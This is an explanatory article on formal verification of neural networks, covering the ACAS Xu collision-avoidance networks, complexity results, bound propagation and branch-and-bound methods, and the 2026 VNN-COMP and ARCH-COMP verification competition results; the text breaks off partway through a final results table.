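# What neural network verification competitions reveal about scaling formal safety guarantees

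## What is neural network verification, and what do the competitions measure?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some range, not just on the inputs that have been tested. Much of the early work concerned networks for safety-critical jobs such as aircraft collision avoidance, where a rare error can kill people. The methods work well on small networks and much less well on large ones. Two yearly competitions, VNN-COMP and the AINNCS category of ARCH-COMP, provide a public record of where the difficulty begins. That record also matters outside aviation, because several proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on similar proofs about far larger systems.

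### Testing a network and proving something about it

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern because certified avionics hardware has little memory. Researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives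 the advice with the lowest score. Between the inputs and outputs are 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. A ReLU neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues objected that such simulations cannot show that a network has no faults, and this holds however many are run. A table has finitely many entries, whereas a network produces an output for every combination of real-valued inputs. Testing a hundred values of each of the five inputs would take ten billion runs and still leave the values in between untested. The network could fail on those untested inputs, since tiny changes to an input sometimes change a network's output completely.

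A proof also covers the inputs that tests miss. Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The third, for example, applies to every encounter in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about three and a half degrees) of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the drone, with the drone moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In all such encounters, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

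A *specification* states that for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) lies in a set Y. For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the photograph's label.

The meaning of a verification result depends on the choice of X and Y. A proof of the third property rules out one kind of bad advice in one kind of encounter, but it does not establish that two aircraft following the advice will miss each other, which Katz and colleagues left to later work. A network can also fail a specification and still behave acceptably. Their second property was false for 35 networks, and on reflection they judged the behaviour acceptable.

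An *instance* is one verification problem, consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification is *verified* if the tool proves it, and *falsified* if the tool finds a counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If the tool does neither in time, the outcome is *unknown*.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved, and *complete* if it always reaches the right answer given enough time. Neither property implies the other. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 VNN-COMP, looks for a counterexample, then tries one quick style of proof, and reports "unknown" if both fail. This design is sound but not complete. SobolBox, another 2026 entry, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find and may report that a specification holds if none of them violates it. Its author fairly describes such results as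 "high-confidence but unsound", since the search tests the specification without proving it. A complete verifier can still return "unknown" on any actual instance, because completeness guarantees an answer only when time is unlimited.

### What the hardness theorem implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, but a method fast enough to settle every case would also yield fast methods for a large family of other problems, none of which anyone knows how to solve quickly in general.

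Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, a clause being three variables or negated variables joined by "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then the negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ has the value

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The "max" is just what a ReLU neuron computes. A final neuron adds up the n clauses, and its value reaches n only if the assignment satisfies all of them. Any verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly as well.

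The proof needs inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, but network inputs can also take values in between. Katz and colleagues added a small group of neurons to exclude these values. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that these neurons excluded nothing, and replaced them with two ReLUs that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. With this change, the theorem still holds. The new proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of combinations of ReLU states. Once each ReLU is fixed as either passing its input on or outputting zero, what remains is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, such combinations.

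Strictly speaking, NP-completeness applies to the search for a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows is coNP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there is no general reason to expect a true specification to have a short proof.

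*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification stays NP-complete even for networks only four neurons wide, provided they can be deep. Having few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, helps only to a limited extent. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on each of which it is a linear function, and one can verify it by checking the regions one at a time. With d inputs and n neurons in each of k hidden layers, the number of regions grows at most like n to the power kd. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method does essentially better than this enumeration in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For ACAS Xu, with five inputs and fifty neurons in each of six layers, the expression comes to 50³⁰, or roughly 10⁵¹. That is far smaller than 10⁹⁰, but checking that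 many regions is still infeasible.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that hard verification cases do not always depend on exactly chosen weights. Unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently, no sound and complete verifier can be fast for every starting network, even on average over small random noise added to the weights. The construction starts from puzzles in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The gap between the two cases, measured at the network's output, grows in proportion to the number of clauses and exceeds the accumulated effect of small noise on every weight.

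All of these results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical ones. On ACAS Xu, for example, Katz and colleagues found that their search typically went between 20 and 70 case distinctions deep, out of a possible 300. The theorems also don't rule out a verifier that is sound, always fast, and sometimes answers "unknown". But they don't guarantee that trained networks are easy to verify, and no formula predicts the effort from a network's size. Competitions are held because how far verification reaches in practice has to be tested empirically.

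### VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020, after a workshop in 2019. It covers open-loop verification, which checks networks on their own. Academic researchers run it, and the general chairs in 2026 were Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools that year and that the organisers ran them on 3,618 instances.

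The instances are grouped into *benchmarks*, sets of related problems that anyone may propose. The ACAS Xu benchmark, for example, has 186 instances: four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. Some proposals come from prospective users, such as the aerospace company Collins, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Many come from people who build verifiers. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, proposed at least seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track. Several organisers, including Bak and Johnson, also enter tools. This overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, and the organisers publish the benchmarks, result files and scoring scripts, but it means that the community designs the test of its own tools.

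Participating teams also vote on the benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the teams make up the regular track, and any others with at least one vote go into a separately scored extended track. Teams have little reason to vote for problems their tools cannot read. Of the six benchmarks in the 2026 extended track, four were available only in the new version of the competition's specification language. Proposers also adapt their benchmarks to existing tools. The group that contributed networks for database indexing replaced a tree of several networks with one larger network because existing tools could not conveniently handle the original. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence about problems within reach of current tools than about the problems engineers most need solved.

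A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. An "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. There is no bonus for speed within the time limit. A guess raises the score on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time, so a careful team will report "unknown" when it is less sure than that. When tools disagree, the organisers run the reported counterexample through the network to decide which answer is right.

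The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. A benchmark of 12 instances therefore counts as much as one of 1,080, and the final score does not indicate how many instances a tool solved.

The limits on computing matter more for the question of scale. The time limits for all the instances in a benchmark can total at most six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. (Two of the 2026 benchmarks went over, at 11.5 and 15 hours.) For ACAS Xu, the cap leaves 116 seconds per instance, although some of the original runs in 2017 took days. Each team chooses one of three equally priced Amazon cloud machines, two with a single graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processor cores but no graphics processor. An "unknown" at VNN-COMP therefore means only that a tool found no answer within a few minutes, or occasionally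 an hour or so, on one rented machine. The specification may still be provable, and a laboratory with a large budget could presumably settle some of the instances that the competition leaves open.

### The AINNCS category of ARCH-COMP

ACAS Xu advice is useful only if the aircraft that follow it stay apart, which depends on how they move as well as on the network. The second competition covers this closed-loop problem, in which a network repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and issues a command that affects the next state it reads. It is called Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems, and is one category of the "friendly competition" at the yearly workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems.

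One of its benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises once a second whether to climb or descend. The specification requires the two aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart in altitude after each of the first ten steps, for every starting position in a given range, and places no requirement on scores.

The category began in 2019 with three tools and five problems (*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, 2019). In 2026 it had four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, and the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, who include developers of all four tools, explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum open to anyone who registers. All tools run on the same hardware.

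The category does not score or rank its tools. The first report explained that the problems were varied and the category was new, and the 2026 report describes the aim as a survey of what existing tools can do. Each team reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" for the instances it attempted, along with the time taken. Teams have considerable freedom in their methods. They tune their tools to each problem, and some change the problem itself. For example, immrax treats the network as responding continuously, while in the benchmarks it issues commands at fixed intervals. On one pendulum benchmark, immrax falsified a specification that the other three tools verified.

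## How does a verifier prove a claim about every input in a region?

A verifier cannot run a network on every input in a region, so it calculates bounds on the output that hold across the whole region. If every output within these bounds satisfies the specification, the network satisfies it for every input in the region. Often the bounds are too loose to prove this, so the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation on each.

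A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show each step. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1, and the output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 2.5. This holds because the maximum of y is 2 (for instance at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1), but the verifier has to prove it without being given that maximum.

### From intervals to linear bounds

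*Bound propagation* means computing guaranteed lower and upper limits for each layer from those of the layer before. The simplest version uses intervals. The values entering the two neurons are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each lies between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This takes very little computing, but the upper limit of 4 is above 2.5, so it doesn't prove the claim.

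In fact y cannot come near 4, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1. Intervals bound each quantity separately, without accounting for the inputs the neurons share. The result is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible value and usually some impossible ones. A proof about this larger set also holds for the network, so the method is sound.

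Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. Let z be the input to a ReLU neuron, and let l and u be its lower and upper limits. If l is at least 0, the neuron always passes z on, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. In both situations the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as a linear function. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is *unstable*: its input can have either sign within the region, so both possibilities need covering. The verifier then replaces the ReLU by three inequalities:

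ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph these enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and the ReLU function runs along its two lower sides. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying it to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because x₂ cancels out. This proves that y never exceeds 3.5, but not that it never exceeds 2.5. Specifications with a wide margin therefore take much less computation to prove than tight ones.

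For deeper networks, a method called CROWN starts from the output and substitutes such inequalities backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Where a neuron's output has a negative weight, an upper bound on the result requires a lower bound on the neuron. CROWN uses the line αz as this lower bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows that the line is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier can therefore adjust the slopes of thousands of neurons to tighten the final bound while keeping it sound.

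A linear program can give tighter bounds by using the whole triangle for every neuron, but it is slow. In the experiments of *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), one such program took 0.17 seconds on an image classifier with 1,226 ReLU neurons and more than two seconds on one with 4,804. Even the linear program cannot improve on the bound of 3 in the example, because the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where each actually outputs 1. Methods that relax each neuron separately share this limit, which researchers call the *convex relaxation barrier*.

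A bound on several neurons together can overcome the barrier. The two neurons in the example satisfy ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1, and the right-hand side equals x₁ + 1, which directly gives the exact maximum of 2. Finding such joint bounds in a large network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, computed them for only a few selected neurons. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness problems on small digit classifiers.

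### Branch and bound

Most verifiers accept the looser bound and split the problem. In the example, the verifier can first consider the two possible signs of z₁.

If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0. Then y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2, and this case is finished.

If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z₁. The second remains unstable, and its triangle gives the bound y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of z₂. The output is y = 2x₁ when z₂ ≥ 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ when z₂ ≤ 0, and neither can exceed 2.

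The three cases give the exact maximum, and the specification holds. This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The verifier splits a problem into cases and bounds each one until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Verifiers also test individual inputs during the search. If the specification had required y to stay below 1.5, a single run at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 would have disproved it.

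Each split turns one case into two, so k unstable neurons can lead to as many as 2ᵏ cases. Once every sign is fixed, only a linear program remains, and no further splits are necessary. The example had two unstable neurons and so at most four cases, but it needed only three because the bounds settled one case early.

Even with such savings, the number of cases still grows exponentially. If a network adds up the outputs of ten copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, the true maximum is 20. Each copy contributes 2 to the bound in any of its three finished cases and 3 otherwise, so a proof that the sum never exceeds 20 must cover every combination of finished cases. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for the 20 unstable neurons, compared with a ceiling of about a million. With twenty copies, there are about 3.5 billion. A person would see that the ten copies are independent and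 bound each one separately, which takes only 30 cases, but the neurons of a trained network do not usually split into independent groups.

The order of the splits also matters. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) gives the example of a small network whose two neurons receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is never negative. If the first neuron is off, x₁ is at most 0, so the second must also be off, and the case closes immediately. A verifier that splits on the second neuron first closes neither half. Swisa and Katz trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the splits on ACAS Xu problems, and it reduced average solving time by 6% to 56% compared with Marabou's existing rules.

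### Why some networks have more unstable neurons

The number of neurons matters less than how many are unstable, which depends partly on the region. If x₁ runs only from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.25 to 0.25, z₁ and z₂ are always positive, so neither neuron is unstable, y is 2x₁, and the verifier has nothing to split. In an image classifier, allowing each pixel to change more widens the range of every neuron's input, so more of these ranges include zero. The triangles of neurons that were already unstable also grow, which loosens the bounds.

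Depth makes the bounds looser because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before. Suppose the example had another neuron that computes ReLU(y − 2.5). This neuron is always off, since y never exceeds 2, but a verifier whose upper bound on y is 3 has to treat it as unstable. In a related result, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* found that recomputing the linear bounds after shrinking the region improved them on both networks tested, and more so on the deeper one, from ACAS Xu.

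Training can also change the number of unstable neurons. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers to have fewer of them, which made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from making the weights sparse. Certified training takes this idea further. Ladner and colleagues explain that ReluSplitter, a program behind one of the 2026 VNN-COMP benchmarks, instead rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the network still computes the same function. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself.

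*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) shows that inputs typically produce far fewer sign combinations than the theoretical maximum, both before and throughout training. This helps explain why verification works at all on networks with thousands of neurons. Verification is still difficult because the verifier has to prove that the missing combinations are impossible, and with loose bounds it may have to examine many of them one by one.

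### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neurons. In the example, it could divide the range of x₁ into −1 to 0, 0 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1. The triangle bounds on y are then about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes, the same number of cases as before, prove that y never exceeds 2.5. However, input splitting with these bounds cannot prove the exact limit of 2, which neuron splitting did prove. Any box with a corner at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 contains points on both sides of z₂ = 0, so the second neuron remains unstable and the bound stays slightly above 2, however small the box.

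When a network has few inputs, the benefits of splitting them usually outweigh this weakness. A smaller input box tightens the bounds of every layer, whereas fixing a neuron's sign does not automatically tighten the bounds of earlier layers. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reports that, on 188 ACAS Xu problems, the original Reluplex program, which splits neurons, solved 79% within two hours, while a new program that split the five inputs solved 98% within one hour. Other changes account for part of this difference, since the new program also had a faster linear-programming solver, and a simple version of input splitting did only slightly better than an otherwise similar method that split neurons. Most of the gain came from tighter bounds and a better choice of which input to split.

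A network with few inputs also has fewer linear regions to separate, which favours input splitting. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that verifying a shallow ReLU network takes time polynomial in the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. For a network with one hidden layer of P neurons and d inputs, *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows that its method needs at most on the order of P^(2d + 1) rounds. The exponent is 11 for five inputs and 6,145 for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

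Input splitting is impractical for images. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, while halving each of 3,072 produces about 10⁹²⁵. Splitting only a few pixels achieves little, because a neuron typically adds up many of them and its range hardly changes. Fixing the sign of an influential neuron, however, removes its triangle completely. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses only neuron splitting, which it describes as far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs.

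The choice also depends on the activation function. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) says that input splitting works with any common activation function, but neuron splitting gives a complete method only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. A smooth function such as the sigmoid stays curved however many times it is split, so some error always remains. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

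### The main families of tools

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, represents the family built on linear bound propagation. The α refers to the adjustable slopes. The β refers to a way of including the splits in the bounds. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, for example, the verifier can add βz₁ to an upper bound on y for any β ≥ 0. The bound remains valid, because the added term is never negative within the case. But it lowers the bound at points of the box where z₁ is negative, which do not belong to the case anyway, and the maximum over the box may fall as a result.

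These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, report that branch and bound with this method ran up to a thousand times faster than versions that solved a linear program for each case. The method is less precise because it relaxes each neuron separately, and because existing implementations usually calculate the inner layers' bounds once, at the start, and reuse them. Recalculating them for every case would take too long. The verifier therefore examines more cases than a more precise method would, but spends far less time on each.

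NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses conflict-driven search, a method taken from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it proves that a combination of neuron signs cannot occur in any counterexample, it records the combination as a *conflict* and avoids it afterward. In Swisa and Katz's small network, the first neuron cannot be off while the second is on. Once this conflict is recorded, whenever the search switches the second neuron on, it can immediately switch the first on too. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reused conflicts across problems on the same network, which made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. Recording conflicts is worthwhile only when they are short, because a conflict that lists every decision on a branch excludes only that branch, which the search has already finished. NeuralSAT also still needs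 bounds to find the conflicts.

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT use *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of all points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. In the example, a zonotope exactly represents the possible pairs (z₁, z₂), which form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Intervals cover the surrounding square, including the impossible corner (2, 2) that produced the bound of 4. Zonotopes lose precision at an unstable neuron, where the standard method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1. The upper line again gives a bound of 3. The lower one gives y ≥ x₁, which allows y to be −1, although a sum of ReLUs is never negative. But zonotopes describe a whole set of outputs rather than a limit in one direction, which is useful when a network's output feeds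 into a physical system.

*Star sets*, the basis of nnenum (Stony Brook) and NNV (Vanderbilt), extend this representation by allowing linear constraints on the multipliers. A verifier can then handle an unstable neuron exactly by cutting the set in two. In the example, this produces four stars, which together give the true output range of 0 to 2. If a specification is false, NNV can return the complete set of inputs that violate it, whereas most tools return a single counterexample. The exact method is slow because the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, and finding the limits of a star requires solving linear programs. Both tools therefore try faster approximations first and use the exact method only when those fail.

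According to Ladner and colleagues, the best-performing tools in 2026, as in 2025, combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. Tools from the other families have adopted similar methods. nnenum has added bounds similar to CROWN's, as its developers note in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, a newcomer that took second place in 2026, combines CROWN-style slopes, zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bounds alone prove far fewer specifications. SuperSimple, which uses CROWN's bounds without splitting, proved 544 in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

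### Cutting planes and clipping

Since the number of cases is the main cost, much recent work tries to make each finished case eliminate others. A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that every remaining counterexample would have to satisfy. Let r be 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. If the search has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off, the verifier can add

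r₁ + r₂ − r₃ ≤ 1.

Only the excluded combination violates this inequality. α,β-CROWN collects such cuts during its search with a method called BICCOS. They apply throughout the search, even where the verifier has not yet split those neurons. There the relaxed problem allows r to take values between 0 and 1, and the cut rules out some of these as well. Because the cut links several neurons, it can also tighten bounds beyond the limit set by the convex relaxation barrier.

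Cuts of this kind come from cases that the verifier has already solved. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, instead look for useful facts in advance. Their program temporarily fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, and records which other neurons this forces to one sign. It uses these facts to close cases and to shorten existing cuts, since a cut that mentions fewer neurons excludes more cases. Adding the technique to Marabou and α,β-CROWN let them prove up to 34% more specifications.

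Clip-and-Verify, part of α,β-CROWN since 2025, uses bounds that prove a claim over only part of a region. In the running example, the first linear bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, proves the limit of 2.5 only where x₁ is at most 0.5. The verifier can discard that part and calculate a second bound on the remaining strip, where x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1. The second bound is 2.4, which completes the proof without splitting anything.

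The boundary of the proved part is usually slanted, so the remainder is not a box. Zhou and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the region to the smallest box that contains the remainder and re-evaluates the stored bounds over it. On one network with about 6,200 neurons in its inner layers, relaxed clipping took 0.3 seconds per case, while recalculating the bounds from scratch took 10 seconds. *Complete clipping* uses the slanted boundary itself to tighten the bounds of individual neurons, which is more precise but takes longer.

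On a benchmark of neural controllers with six inputs, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. It needed 17 times fewer cases than relaxed clipping there but took only 15% less time, and on a benchmark of networks for database systems it took more than twice as long. On a set of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN's basic method proved 119 specifications, and adding both cuts and clipping raised this to 131, out of at most 168 that could be true. Such a modest gain is to be expected, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. In the worst case, a 27-fold reduction in cases offsets fewer than five additional unstable neurons.

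## How large a network can be verified on its own?

The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 specifications for it. On a set of image classifiers with about a million parameters or fewer, the same tool left 28 of 180 instances unresolved. Verification therefore has no single size limit. The difficulty depends mostly on how many inputs a specification allows to vary, how far they may vary, and how the network was trained.

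### The 2026 results

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these, or 94%, by proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It solved every instance in 13 benchmarks. The overall figure is somewhat inflated because almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose sentence classifiers have only about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, the share is 91%.

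Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left unresolved, 199 come from six sets of image classifiers. The specifications for these classifiers usually allow thousands of inputs to vary at once, which rules out input splitting.

The table shows eight of the benchmarks, with results from the tool that solved the most instances of each. Where time limits differ within a benchmark, the table gives the average limit.

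| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Time limit (seconds) | Proved / disproved / open | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | flight conditions, within set ranges | 116 | 139 / 47 / 0 | 100% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | every pixel | 30 | 25 / 127 / 28 | 84% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | every pixel | 480 | 0 / 36 / 9 | 80% |
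| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | every pixel | 100 | 127 / 33 / 40 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | every pixel | 100 | 139 / 39 / 22 | 89% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera position, by about 0.01 mm, or angle | 210 | 93 / 6 / 1 | 99% |
| TLL Verify Bench (artificial networks) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 600 | 20 / 12 / 0 | 100% |
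| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel value to all of them | 1,200 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 100% |

The last column counts counterexamples and proofs equally, but only a proof gives a guarantee. On the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their weights to −1 or 1, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances but proved none of the specifications. On the CORA benchmark it solved 84%, but 127 of the 180 specifications were false. At most 53 could be true, and it proved 25 of those.

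Finding counterexamples is much easier to scale than proving that none exist. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, ran without a graphics processor and still found 126 of the 127 counterexamples on the CORA benchmark. On CIFAR-100, it found all 33 counterexamples that any tool found but proved nothing. The number of proofs is therefore a more useful measure of how far guarantees scale.

### Why the number of parameters is misleading

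A verifier has to bound the effects of whatever the specification allows to vary. If most inputs stay fixed, large parts of the network compute constants, and their size hardly affects how difficult the network is to verify.

VGG-16 is the clearest example. It has 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each), but some of the specifications allow only one of them to change. Each filter in the first layer covers a patch of three by three pixels, so changing one value affects nine positions in each of the layer's 64 output maps, or 576 of its 3.2 million neurons. Only these 576 can be unstable in the first layer, because the others receive the same input as before. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers.

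Other specifications in the same benchmark allow all 150,528 values to vary. Their difficulty depends on the size of the permitted change. Bounds tighten as that change shrinks, so even simple bounds can prove robustness to a small enough change in any image that the network classifies correctly with some margin. The 18 proofs show that current software can process a network this large, but they are much weaker evidence about whether VGG-16 would withstand changes that a person could see.

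Several of the other large networks also have easy specifications:

- MetaRoom's specifications cover camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera would move further than that from vibration alone.
- Collins's networks for aircraft components have 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness specifications vary only 2 to 16 of them, by 5% to 40%. Seven tools solved all 62 instances.
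- The networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Most of the parameters are zero, because the proposer stacked several separate computations into one network so that more tools could read it. Each network combines at most 64 linear functions. SobolBox, which samples inputs and proves nothing, gave the right answer on all 32 instances.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. The CORA classifiers have only 1,750 ReLU neurons, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 instances unsolved on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. SuperSimple, which calculates bounds without splitting, did better on a benchmark with larger networks. It proved 120 of the 121 true specifications for malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but only 54 of 139 for ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters.

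ReLUSplitter, the program that makes stable neurons unstable, separates difficulty from function altogether. A simple identity shows how such a rewrite is possible. Suppose the input z of a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable and passes z on unchanged. But z can also be written as

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which holds for every z. The right-hand side uses two neurons, and both are unstable, because z − 2 lies between −1 and 1. At z = 2 the triangle relaxation allows the first of them to output 0.5 and the second to output 0, so the verifier's upper bound is 2.5 where the true value is 2. The original network had no such error. The verifier now has to split a neuron to remove it, although no output has changed and the network has gained only a few parameters.

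The rewritten networks in the competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark come from ACAS Xu and three older sets of image classifiers, and have between 13,000 and 625,000 parameters. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 ReLUSplitter instances (78%) in 2025. That year it also solved all 18 instances for VGG-16, which has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest rewritten network. In 2026 it solved all 120 ReLUSplitter instances, but the set was different, so progress can't be measured by comparing the two scores.

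None of this makes size irrelevant. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested networks of two widths for a 2026 benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. All of them had undergone certified training, which makes a network's properties easier to prove. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and permitted change per pixel | Accuracy (narrow / wide) | Timeouts (narrow / wide) |
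|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% / 85.4% | 6.6% / 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% / 57.7% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% / 41.9% | 2.4% / 4.0% |

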